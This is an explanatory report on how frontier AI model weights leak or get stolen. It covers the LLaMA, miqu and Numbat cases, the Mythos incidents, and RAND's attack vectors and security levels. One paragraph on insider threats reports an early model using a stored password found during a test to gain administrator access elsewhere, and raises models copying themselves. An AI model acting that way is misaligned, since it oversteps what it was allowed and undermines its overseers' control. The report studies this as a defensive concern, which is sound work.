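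Little else supports the suspicion. Mistral had no obvious need for secrecy, since it had already published its 7B model under a licence that, as Clark (2023) pointed out in *Import AI 342*, let people use it without restrictions. It was also selling a closed model. Willison noted in December 2023 that Mistral's new paid service included Mistral Medium, which the company claimed was competitive with GPT-4. Giving away a closely related model would have undercut Mistral Medium, and admitting that a customer had leaked it could have made other customers and investors nervous.

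A leak is more likely than a deliberate release, but that explanation relies on Mistral's word. Mensch did not name the customer or the employee, and he published no evidence from the watermark. A developer that had promised to keep its weights private could give the same account to hide a deliberate release, which is a problem for any agreement based on such promises.

### From Llama 2 to miqu

Mensch said Mistral had retrained miqu from Meta's Llama 2, rather than training a model from scratch, because it wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers. It did so as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. A commenter on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, took this to mean continued pretraining, in which a developer keeps training another model's weights on more text. Meta had deliberately released Llama 2 in July 2023, six months before miqu leaked.

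One user who replied to the removal request claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the LLaMA leak. This is doubtful, since Zuckerberg already favoured open publication.

Since Llama 2 was already public, the miqu leak added only Mistral's improvements to it. Nexesenex's tests give a rough idea of their size. A three-bit version of Llama 2 that another group had adapted for longer texts answered 44% of the science questions correctly, against 57% for a three-bit miqu. Some of this difference may come from miqu's training to follow instructions, which the Llama 2 version may not have had. Even so, the public got the benefit of training that Mistral had paid for.

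It is unclear whether the leak cost Mistral much money. If miqu was nearly as good as Mistral Medium, some people had a free substitute for a paid product, although businesses could not safely rely on an unlicensed copy. Mistral was also about to move on to a stronger model. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Gil quotes Mensch as saying that about 1,000 customers arrived almost at once when Mistral Large became available on Microsoft's Azure cloud. This suggests the leak did not seriously hurt sales, but we can't tell from it how many customers Mistral would have had without the leak.

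| | LLaMA (2023) | miqu-1-70b (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who held the copy** | Researchers whom Meta had approved, eventually thousands of them | A few early-access customers of Mistral |
| **Who published it** | A 4chan user, "llamanon", apparently using a link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant | "Miqu Dev"; Mensch blamed an unnamed employee of a customer |
| **What became public** | All four sizes at full precision, 235 GB in total | One 70B model in three compressed versions of 25.5 to 48.8 GB |
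| **How the owner responded** | Neither confirmed nor denied the leak, and sent takedown requests | Confirmed the leak within about three days, asked for attribution and left the files up |
| **What the owner lost** | Control over who could use its newest language models, which it was not selling | Control of an older model, perhaps an early version of one it was selling |

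## Have the weights of a closed frontier model ever been stolen?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral have all had security incidents since then, but as of 30 November 2026 none was confirmed to have included the theft of a closed model's weights. Outsiders and insiders did obtain other things, such as source code, draft documents and access to a restricted model.

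The latest relevant company statement is from 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security around its weights. He added that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*).

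That is some evidence against a recent theft that Anthropic knows about, since a newly listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads shareholders. But Amodei was explaining one delay. He did not claim that nobody had ever taken Anthropic's weights, and he could not speak for other companies or rule out unnoticed thefts.

### What counts as a confirmed theft

LLaMA and miqu do not contradict the finding. Whoever leaked LLaMA probably broke a licence rather than stealing anything, and Mistral has never said whether the customer's employee who leaked miqu was allowed to have it. In both cases the developer had given complete copies to outsiders, so even a proven theft from one of those outsiders would be weak evidence about a laboratory that gives out none.

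Bengio and colleagues could also only count published incidents, because their report synthesises existing research. They list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that reviewed it. Reviewers at those companies may have known of incidents unknown to outsiders, but a company that wanted to keep a theft secret would have been unlikely to disclose it in comments on a public report.

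An older case comes closer to a theft of private weights. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, acknowledged that intruders had broken into its code repositories. Soon afterwards, a torrent circulated of what users believed was its image model. NovelAI had made that model by training Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, on more pictures.

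If the files were genuine, as the many hobbyists who used them believed, intruders stole a company's private weights and published them three years before Bengio and colleagues wrote. The case doesn't answer the question about frontier laboratories, because NovelAI was a small firm and its model was a modified version of one that anybody could download. But it is a reason to read the 2025 finding as covering only confirmed cases at the kind of developer Bengio and colleagues had in mind.

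### Documents about Mythos, then access to it

Anthropic's Claude Mythos was involved in two incidents in the spring of 2026. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was testing a new model with early customers, which its reporters had learned from a draft blog post in a data store that anyone could search.

Security researchers Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge found the exposed store of Anthropic files. It held close to 3,000 unpublished items, according to Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model*. Anthropic's publishing system gave every uploaded file a public address unless somebody changed the setting, and the company blamed "human error". Anthropic closed off access after Fortune told it about the exposure.

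The store contained draft descriptions of the model and some unrelated material, including plans for a retreat for European chief executives, but no weights. The drafts described Mythos as far ahead of every other model at cyber tasks, which suggested that its weights would be valuable. After Anthropic announced the model, Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* concluded that the incentive to steal the company's weights had gone up significantly.

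In April a group from an online forum used Claude Mythos Preview without permission, getting in through the environment of one of Anthropic's outside vendors. Anthropic was offering the model only to selected organisations. According to Kyars (2026), a blogger summarising press reports, an earlier breach helped the group. Attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, software that many companies use to connect to AI models, and Mercor, a contractor that works with AI developers, was among the companies affected. Information from the Mercor breach helped the forum group work out how Anthropic named the locations of its models, and so guess where Mythos was.

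This account is second-hand, and the attackers may have exaggerated when they claimed to have taken terabytes of Mercor's data. But the sequence of events is plausible, and it involves several organisations whose security Anthropic did not control.

The group got answers from the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy its files, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. Kyars argues that frontier laboratories now have to guard access to their models as carefully as the weights. That is right for a model whose main danger is that it finds ways into other people's computers, because an intruder can do a lot of damage with a few weeks of access.

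A security expert named Lindner told Fortune (2026) in April that if a random Discord forum could get access to Mythos, then China had already breached it. The reasoning has some force. A state has more money, time and skill than a group of hobbyists, so security that hobbyists can get past is unlikely to stop it.

But Lindner offered no evidence that China had done so, and he was talking about access to models, not theft of their weights. To steal the weights, someone who can send requests through a vendor's account would still have to reach the servers that store them and copy out an enormous amount of data. State hackers also have easier ways to use a company's models. Techzine mentions a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to get into roughly 30 organisations before Anthropic disrupted it.

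### Source code

Claude Code's source code leaked to the public in March 2026. The tool runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, so its code contains no weights. People who read the code could learn how Anthropic had built the tool and find hints about unreleased products.

Some of Mistral's code leaked in May 2026, and in September somebody offered Mistral code for sale. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the company denied a second break-in and that the code for sale closely resembled the May material. If it was the same code, listing the September sale as a separate leak would count the May leak twice.

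Leaked code can help an intruder reach a model's weights, because repositories often contain passwords, the addresses of storage systems and instructions for loading a model. The NovelAI torrent contained code and what appeared to be model files, although the company's first announcement concerned its repositories. Neither the Claude Code leak nor the Mistral leak is known to have led anyone to weights. A thief would also have had less to gain from Mistral, because the company publishes many of its models.

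### Conversations and trade secrets

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder on 30 September. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room about two days earlier. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

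The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Investigators say that cameras recorded him nearly a dozen times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use. According to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), OpenAI then put a camera in the room and filmed him checking behind the television. Staff also found a similar recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere.

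No court had tested these allegations at the time of the arrest. The complaint does not explain what he wanted the recordings for. OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge concerns only eavesdropping. Recordings could reveal what executives think of the next model or where they believe their security is weak, but they would not give anyone a copy of the model.

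The best example of a proven theft by an insider is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential files about the chips, systems and software that Google uses to train AI models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

According to prosecutors, he pasted the contents of Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which evaded Google's monitoring. He started in May 2022, and Google found those uploads only at the end of 2023.

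Ding took documents about building and running AI infrastructure, and the case involved no weights. A frontier model's weights are far larger than a set of PDFs, and copying them would be harder to disguise as ordinary office work. The case still shows that a large company with good security can miss an insider's copying for more than a year.

### Numbat, and how to test a claimed leak

In November 2026 a Hugging Face user called burner22 uploaded what would have been, if real, the first stolen frontier model to reach the public. In *numbat*, burner22's page describes the files as a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training, from Anthropic's next Mythos-class model. The model supposedly had about 14 trillion parameters and had completed 1,830,000 of roughly 1.96 million training steps. Others disputed that the upload was real.

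The uploader's first argument is the name, numbat. The leaked Claude Code source contains the comment "Remove this section when we launch numbat", so Anthropic apparently did have an unreleased model with that codename. But the source had been public since March, so anyone could have taken the name from it.

The next argument is that the files are consistent with each other, and burner22 provides two commands to check this. One counts the blocks of numbers in the first of the 772 files. The other prints the model's total size, 7.72 TB, but reads that figure from an index that burner22 wrote and uploaded. burner22 also claims that every block decodes correctly and has a place in the accompanying software. Files of random numbers in the right format could pass all of these checks.

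The file sizes are consistent with a model of 14 trillion weights. The files use a four-bit Nvidia format in which every 16 weights share an eight-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.5 bits on average and 14 trillion weights need about 7.9 TB. The format packs two weights into each byte, so a counter that treats each byte as one parameter would report about half the true number. That could explain why Hugging Face's automatic counter shows only 6.8 trillion parameters. The sizes therefore don't show that the files are fake, but a careful forger would also have got them right.

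The uploader also claims that the model's design matches what people would expect of Anthropic's next model. Anthropic does not publish its designs, so those expectations are guesses, and the main components on the list come from published research. Oddly, according to burner22, Anthropic's evaluation team stored the checkpoint in this Nvidia format to run it on Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Anthropic could have had reasons to do that, but a forger using Nvidia's public software would have ended up with the same files.

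The timing doesn't fit well either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, reports that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, but Numbat was supposedly 93% of the way through. The two may be different training runs, so this is only weak evidence against the upload.

The obvious test is to run the model. Unlike random numbers, a real model predicts the next word of an unfamiliar text far better than chance, even without training for conversation. By burner22's own estimate, just holding the weights would take about 85 Trainium2 chips. A cloud company could afford the experiment, but most of the people arguing about the upload could not.

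Another test takes less computation and needs only part of the files. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word or fragment of a word, and after training, related words have similar lists. The list for "Paris" should be closer to the one for "London" than to the one for "spoon". If the lists show no such pattern, the files are junk. If the pattern is there, the tester still has to compare the lists with those of public models, since a forger could have copied them from one.

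Even if a supposedly stolen model worked, that would not prove where it came from. Someone would have to compare it with something known to be the developer's, as people did with LLaMA and miqu.

| Test | LLaMA (2023) | miqu (2024) | Numbat (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compare the files with a genuine copy** | An engineer did so and found that they matched | Only Mistral and its customers could | Only Anthropic, or someone with a copy from it, could |
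| **Compare the answers with the official model** | Unnecessary | Users found them nearly identical to Mistral Medium's | No official version is available to query |
| **Run the model** | One user was experimenting with it within about half an hour of downloading | Users were testing it at home within about a day | Needs about 85 data-centre chips, by the uploader's estimate |
| **Ask the owner** | Meta neither confirmed nor denied the leak, but sent takedown requests | Mistral confirmed it within about three days | No known confirmation |

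Anthropic could settle the matter quickly by comparing the upload with its saved checkpoints. An admission would be convincing, as Mensch's was, because companies rarely invent embarrassing leaks. A denial would be less convincing, since a company that had lost its weights would have a strong reason to deny it. A copyright notice would also be informative, because the sender has to claim to act for the owner of the material.

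The page stayed up long enough to record 5,846 downloads in a month. Anthropic would probably have wanted a genuine checkpoint removed at once, although Mistral's tolerance of miqu shows that owners do not always ask for removal. When readers asked how burner22 had got the files, the reply was "Can't say more than what's already in the repo." The page contains nothing that would have required access to Anthropic's systems, so it is most likely a fabrication.

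### Why silence is weak evidence

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company whose weights are stolen won't find anything missing. It may notice an unusual login or a large transfer if it is watching the right system at the time. If the thief copies the weights from a cloud host or a customer, the company depends on that host or customer to notice the theft and report it.

Whether the public hears about a theft also depends on the thief's motive. Criminals who want money have to advertise what they stole, as the seller of Mistral's code did, or demand a ransom from the victim. An intelligence service gains nothing from announcing a theft. It can study and use the model in private, and it may lose its access to the company's systems if the victim finds out. Espionage is therefore the kind of theft the public is least likely to hear about.

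Companies that discover a theft have reasons to keep it secret. An announcement could frighten customers and investors, attract regulators and reveal to the thief how the company detected the intrusion. Police may also ask the company to stay quiet while they investigate. The criminal complaint in the OpenAI case did not name the employer, although the company and the Department of Justice did.

Outsiders revealed most of the known incidents. Fortune told Anthropic about its exposed documents, and strangers found LLaMA and miqu on public websites before the owners said anything. The recorder at OpenAI is a partial exception, since the company's own staff found it and went to the FBI. If a theft left no public trace, the public would learn of it only if the victim disclosed it.

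US rules require a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Anthropic, which has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, is subject to this requirement. The company judges what is material, and the attorney general can permit a delay on national security grounds. Developers that are not publicly traded generally do not have this duty.

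CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings in the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that state-backed hackers or insiders could obtain information about its models, that people could get jobs there under false identities, and that outsiders could pressure employees to share secrets. These warnings show what Anthropic worries about, but they are not an admission that any of it has happened. A prospectus lists what might go wrong, and companies have legal reasons to make the list long.

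The same filing mentioned that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to strengthen protection against weight theft. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check this, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. The author still believes that Anthropic did change something in its schedule, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Similarly, a company's assurance that its weights are safe has some value if the company could get into trouble for lying, but nobody outside can confirm it.

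The public could learn of thefts that companies don't disclose if outsiders work inside those companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access like that of employees. Whether they would hear about a theft and could publish what they heard depends on the terms of their access.

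The absence of reports is much stronger evidence against a public leak than against a secret theft. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has stolen a particular company's weights. If the thief would have posted them online, and the public would notice such a leak 95% of the time, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 1%. If the thief would have kept them secret, and only a fifth of such thefts ever come to light, hearing nothing should lower it only to about 17%.

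These percentages are invented, and the second could be far off because nobody knows how many thefts stay secret. The Numbat upload also suggests that 95% may be too high for very large models. If the next anonymous upload of that size is genuine, few people will be able to run it, and many will assume it is another fake.

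## How do weights get out, and how much can security prevent?

Known incidents are a poor measure of how well developers protect their weights, because a thief may keep a stolen model secret. Comparing the routes an attacker could take with the defences against them is more useful. Good ordinary security practice stops most casual and opportunistic hackers, and a developer that works hard at security can also make theft difficult for criminal gangs and its own staff. No developer can yet count on keeping its weights from a leading state that treats stealing them as a top priority.

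### Thirty-eight routes

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to reach the weights or get closer to them, and sorted them into nine categories. RAND included most of them because it found evidence of their use in the real world. It included some because most of the experts who commented considered them new but likely, and a few because several experts vouched for them, though there was no public proof.

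| Category | Vectors | What the attacker relies on |
|---|---|---|
| **Running unauthorised code** | 4 | Software flaws that let an outsider give commands to the organisation's machines |
| **Compromising existing credentials** | 4 | Passwords and logins that belong to somebody else |
| **Undermining the access control system** | 4 | Weaknesses in the system that checks who may enter |
| **Bypassing the main security system** | 3 | Wrong settings, spare copies, or a less protected way in |
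| **AI-specific attacks** | 5 | Weaknesses in machine learning software, or what a model's answers reveal about it |
| **Nontrivial access to data or networks** | 3 | Eavesdropping, signals that escape from equipment, or a way into an isolated network |
| **Unauthorised physical access** | 7 | Entry to a building or machine, up to armed break-in or military takeover |
| **Supply chain attacks** | 3 | Suppliers, their products, and vendors that hold information |
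| **Human intelligence** | 5 | Bribery, threats, planted job applicants, or access that the organisation itself approved |

Eight of the nine categories of attack would apply to any organisation with valuable secrets. The ninth is specific to AI, and most experts agreed that nobody could be sure how well its attacks would work. It includes distillation, although distillation does not copy the weights.

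The LLaMA and miqu leaks fit best in the human intelligence category, because in both cases the developer had approved the access that led to the leak.

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A company could fix every flaw in its software and still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. But attackers have less of an advantage than this suggests, because many routes take them only part of the way to the weights. RAND counted a vector as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so a real theft might need several in a row, and the developer could catch the thief at any step.

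### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND ranks attackers in five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on their money, skill, staff and existing access. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes, so a developer at SL3 should withstand attackers up to OC3. Each level also requires all the measures of the levels below it.

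| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | OC1: hobbyists, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Login with more than a password, access logs, basic staff training |
| **SL2** | OC2: professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
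| **SL3** | OC3: criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage of weights, restricted ways of using them, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| **SL4** | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
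| **SL5** | OC5: the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A developer that meets a security level can still have its weights stolen by the attackers that level is meant to stop. RAND expects an SL4 system to thwart "most" standard operations by leading state attackers, and says only that one could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system for top-priority operations.

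Attackers can also try repeatedly, whereas RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation using each attack vector was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. If a better-defended company had a hypothetical 95% chance of stopping each operation, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations would succeed is 64%. RAND's OC4 institutions can run more than 100 such operations a year, although they would presumably spread them over many targets.

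Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that plans only against criminals could ignore all eight and believe itself secure. Outsiders also know less about state attacks than about other kinds. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

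The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but agreed much less about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presents its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed judgements about what might work, which nobody has tested against the attackers they describe.

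### Why insiders are hard to stop

Firewalls, passwords and locked doors keep out people who lack permission to enter, but an insider already has it. The developer therefore has to notice when an authorised person does something unauthorised. This can be difficult because a researcher who opens a model to copy it may begin in the same way as one who opens it to run an experiment.

An outsider who takes over an employee's account gets the same advantage as an insider. RAND notes that measures against insiders also work against these outsiders, which is a good reason to adopt them even at a company that trusts its staff. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

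The most obvious insiders are employees, and Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Most presumably don't need access to the weights, but a company that size has to keep track of who does as people join, leave and change jobs. Insiders' motives vary. Anthropic's prospectus warns of espionage under a false identity, while Mistral blamed the miqu leak on over-enthusiasm.

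Contractors and suppliers may have legitimate access. Even if they don't hold weights, their products can give attackers a way in. thezvi reported in October 2026 that red-teamers, who test security by attacking it, had got into Anthropic's workplace chat through flaws in third-party software. An attacker can learn from chat messages who works on a model and how the systems fit together. At SL3, RAND expects suppliers to be about as secure as the developer.

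A cloud host's staff manage the buildings and machines that a model runs on. According to thezvi's account of the filing, Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, and up to $86 billion with the smaller firms Nscale and Lambda. The contracts do not show which of these companies' machines hold complete weights, but a developer that spreads its models over several hosts relies on each host's guards, administrators and software to protect the weights.

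When customers run a model on their own machines, as some Mistral customers did, they hold a copy of the weights and decide who can access it. The developer may never learn who has access.

Each additional organisation that holds a copy of the weights brings its own staff, suppliers and mistakes, so the weights are only as safe as they are with the least careful holder, however good the developer's own security is. Using a cloud host can still be the safer choice. RAND notes that organisations get a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms, so a small company that bought its own servers to avoid involving a host might make its weights easier to steal.

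RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the defenses overlap only partly. This classification fits an employee who acts alone. An employee who is also working for an intelligence agency has the agency's money, training and tools, so a developer that can stop ordinary insiders may not be able to stop an insider with that support.

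Lisa Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that developers should treat their AI systems as a new type of insider threat. Developers increasingly give models access to code and internal tools, and a model with enough access might copy itself or help somebody else to do so. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, an early version of an Anthropic model found a stored password during a cybersecurity test and used it to get administrator access to another organisation's system. An error had left the test connected to the internet. There are no reports that the model took any weights, but a human who did the same inside a developer's network would be much closer to stealing the weights.

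### Human routes, and why know-how is harder to protect

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework from weights to the techniques and design ideas that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 attack vectors. Experts consulted for the paper rated human intelligence operations and other routes outside hacking, especially those that exploit weaknesses in staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers in all five classes, including amateurs.

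An employee can accidentally give away an idea in a conversation or a conference talk, and the listener needs no technical skill to obtain it. Thiergart notes that a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines of code. Nobody can memorise trillions of weights, so a bribed employee would have to copy an enormous file and get it past the company's controls. The 2026 ratings therefore apply less directly to weight theft, although the experts in the 2024 study also agreed that insiders were a significant danger to weights.

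This difference also makes weights easier to keep in one place. A developer can store them on a few secured servers and forbid copies elsewhere. Know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a developer cannot lock all of that away without stopping work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge their job requires. They expect security to conflict with productivity more for know-how than for weights, because protecting know-how restricts ordinary conversations as well as access to files.

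A developer might therefore reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. But a rival could then steal its methods and use them to train a comparable model with less computing power, without stealing the weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models roughly every eight months. Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the methods used to create them.

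### What the main defences cost

**Fewer copies.** Every copy of the weights needs guarding, so the simplest defence is to have fewer of them. RAND treats central storage on a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections. But developers need more than one copy. Training produces checkpoints, experiments produce altered versions, and a service with customers around the world runs faster from several data centres and is less likely to be interrupted by an equipment failure. At SL5, RAND would put security ahead of availability, for example by forbidding engineers to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

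RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to roughly the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. At a company of Anthropic's size, 50 people would be under 1% of the staff. Everyone else would have to wait for those 50 or work through software that lets people use a model without being able to read its files. RAND favours such software because it removes much of the conflict between restricting access and letting researchers work. They can still run experiments, but only the kinds the interface supports, so unusual research becomes slower.

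**Two-person approval** prevents anyone from performing a sensitive action, such as moving the weights, until a colleague has approved it. RAND includes approval by several people at SL3. The rule stops a lone thief and also catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer choosing the wrong destination for a file. However, work must wait until an approver is available, which can delay urgent repairs at night. The rule also protects less if people approve requests out of habit, and it fails if the two colleagues collude or an intruder controls both accounts.

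**Confidential computing.** Developers can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator of the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing keeps the weights in a protected part of the hardware while the model runs. The hardware can first prove which software it is running, and the developer's key system releases the decryption key only if that software is the approved version. This is especially useful with a cloud host, which can then operate the machine without being able to read the model.

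RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that encryption inside the chip was the next strategic step for weight security, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use. Adopting it can require changes to chips, software and data centres, and it makes a running system harder for engineers to inspect when something goes wrong. The developer also has to trust the chip's maker. At SL4 and SL5, RAND adds protection against signals that escape from the equipment, so it evidently does not expect encryption inside the chip to be enough on its own.

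### Slowing the weights down

Because model weights are large, developers can limit theft by limiting how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored each second. The time needed to copy a model out is its size in bits divided by the number of bits per second that the limit allows. At eight bits per byte, a 5-terabyte model is 40 trillion bits, so sending it at one billion bits per second takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours.

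| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 5 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 billion bits per second | 67 minutes |
| 1 billion bits per second | 11 hours |
| 100 million bits per second | 4.6 days |
| 10 million bits per second | 46 days |
| 1 million bits per second | 463 days |

The limit gives the developer time to notice a theft, though it does not make theft impossible. An 11-hour transfer could finish overnight, but a 46-day transfer would have to go undetected the whole time. At the slowest rate in the table, the model would be more than a year old by the time the thief had all of it. Compression weakens the protection because a smaller file takes less time to send.

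A developer can set the limit on outbound data no lower than its normal traffic requires. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so a service that sends out a million tokens per second needs only about 32 million bits per second. At that rate, copying a 5-terabyte model takes about two weeks. Stealing it unnoticed would take longer, because a thief who used the whole limit would block customers' answers, and customers would soon complain.

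Research and maintenance are harder to fit under a limit. Engineers move checkpoints and backups between data centres, and each transfer may involve as much data as a theft of the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this defence. Some called it incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Judging by the sums above, both could be right about different systems, since a tight limit suits a server that only answers customers but would severely disrupt one that supports research.

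At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the network limit, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot switch the limit off. Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, so RAND also wants devices banned near the weights at that level.

### Where developers stand

No public register gives each developer's security level. The best-known outside estimate comes from Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry that is trying to make SL5 possible. In a talk dated 30 May 2025, she said that most frontier laboratories were between finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She added that a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4 and that some were at a much lower level. This was her personal estimate, and she noted that the information was not public. Her work gave her contact with the companies, but it may also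 have given her reason to stress how far they had to go.

She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. RAND's SL2 list already requires developers to keep weights only on servers. A company that adopted most SL3 measures but still allowed copies on laptops would leave open a route that those measures do not cover.

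In a spring 2025 update to its "responsible scaling" policy, Anthropic promised to introduce new security protections before releasing a model that could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical and biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. An earlier version of the policy had included sweeps of its offices for hidden devices, which RAND lists at SL3. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room later showed that this concern was reasonable.

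Tying protection to a model's release is a weakness because a thief can steal the weights earlier. Checkpoints exist from early in training, and a finished model may spend months in internal use before customers see it. In 2026 Anthropic began to address this by delaying training.

Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its October share filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to the wording quoted by Tech Trenches, the company "recently" chose to delay pretraining "for more than a month". Anthropic postponed the start of a run and did not interrupt one, though NDTV's headline calls this a halt. The company repeated the statement in its prospectus at the time of the November share sale, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported.

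Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic presented the six-week delay described in Amodei's essay of 30 November to investors as a risk, and later to the public as leadership on safety. The dates and reasons match, so the two accounts probably describe a single security delay. Amodei said he could extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

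Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the essay also described highly restricted computing clusters that Anthropic had set up for training and running its most sensitive models, and a plan to move more research into similar environments. The company was replacing some outside software with its own, which Claude was helping to write. It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

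Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues could have helped someone steal model weights, but it means that a company with a large security budget had thousands of unfixed faults until recently. Amodei said the scale was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

These measures resemble those RAND lists for SL3 and above, particularly the isolated clusters and the reduced dependence on suppliers. They don't show that Anthropic has reached any particular level, because a level requires all of its measures and outsiders have not checked them.

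The effect on Anthropic is also uncertain. In the filing, the company warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and Mathur reports his estimate that US models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, including two new models on 9 November. The delay could still be substantial, since a delay in pretraining would affect products only months later.

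### Attackers who can still get through

If Thiergart's estimate was right, many laboratories in mid-2025 had dependable protection only against amateurs and opportunistic professionals. A laboratory still finishing SL2 could not count on stopping a determined criminal syndicate or a malicious employee. Even one that had fully reached SL3 would have lacked the measures RAND thinks necessary against ordinary state operations. Developers have probably improved their security since then, but Anthropic's decision to postpone a run suggests that at least one leading company did not think its protection was good enough for its next model.

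No developer could reach SL5 when RAND published its framework in 2024. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a particular problem for companies that sell access to their models, because customers reach the models online. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could still serve a model under SL5.

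Other obstacles are social. Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long for the industry, that many technical staff at AI companies are not US citizens and could not be replaced, and that few top engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre in the desert. Extreme compartmentalisation, which is common in secret government work, would reduce productivity too much. Her group aimed to give US laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. She thought the infrastructure had to be ready within one or two years, and that the effort was probably about three years late.

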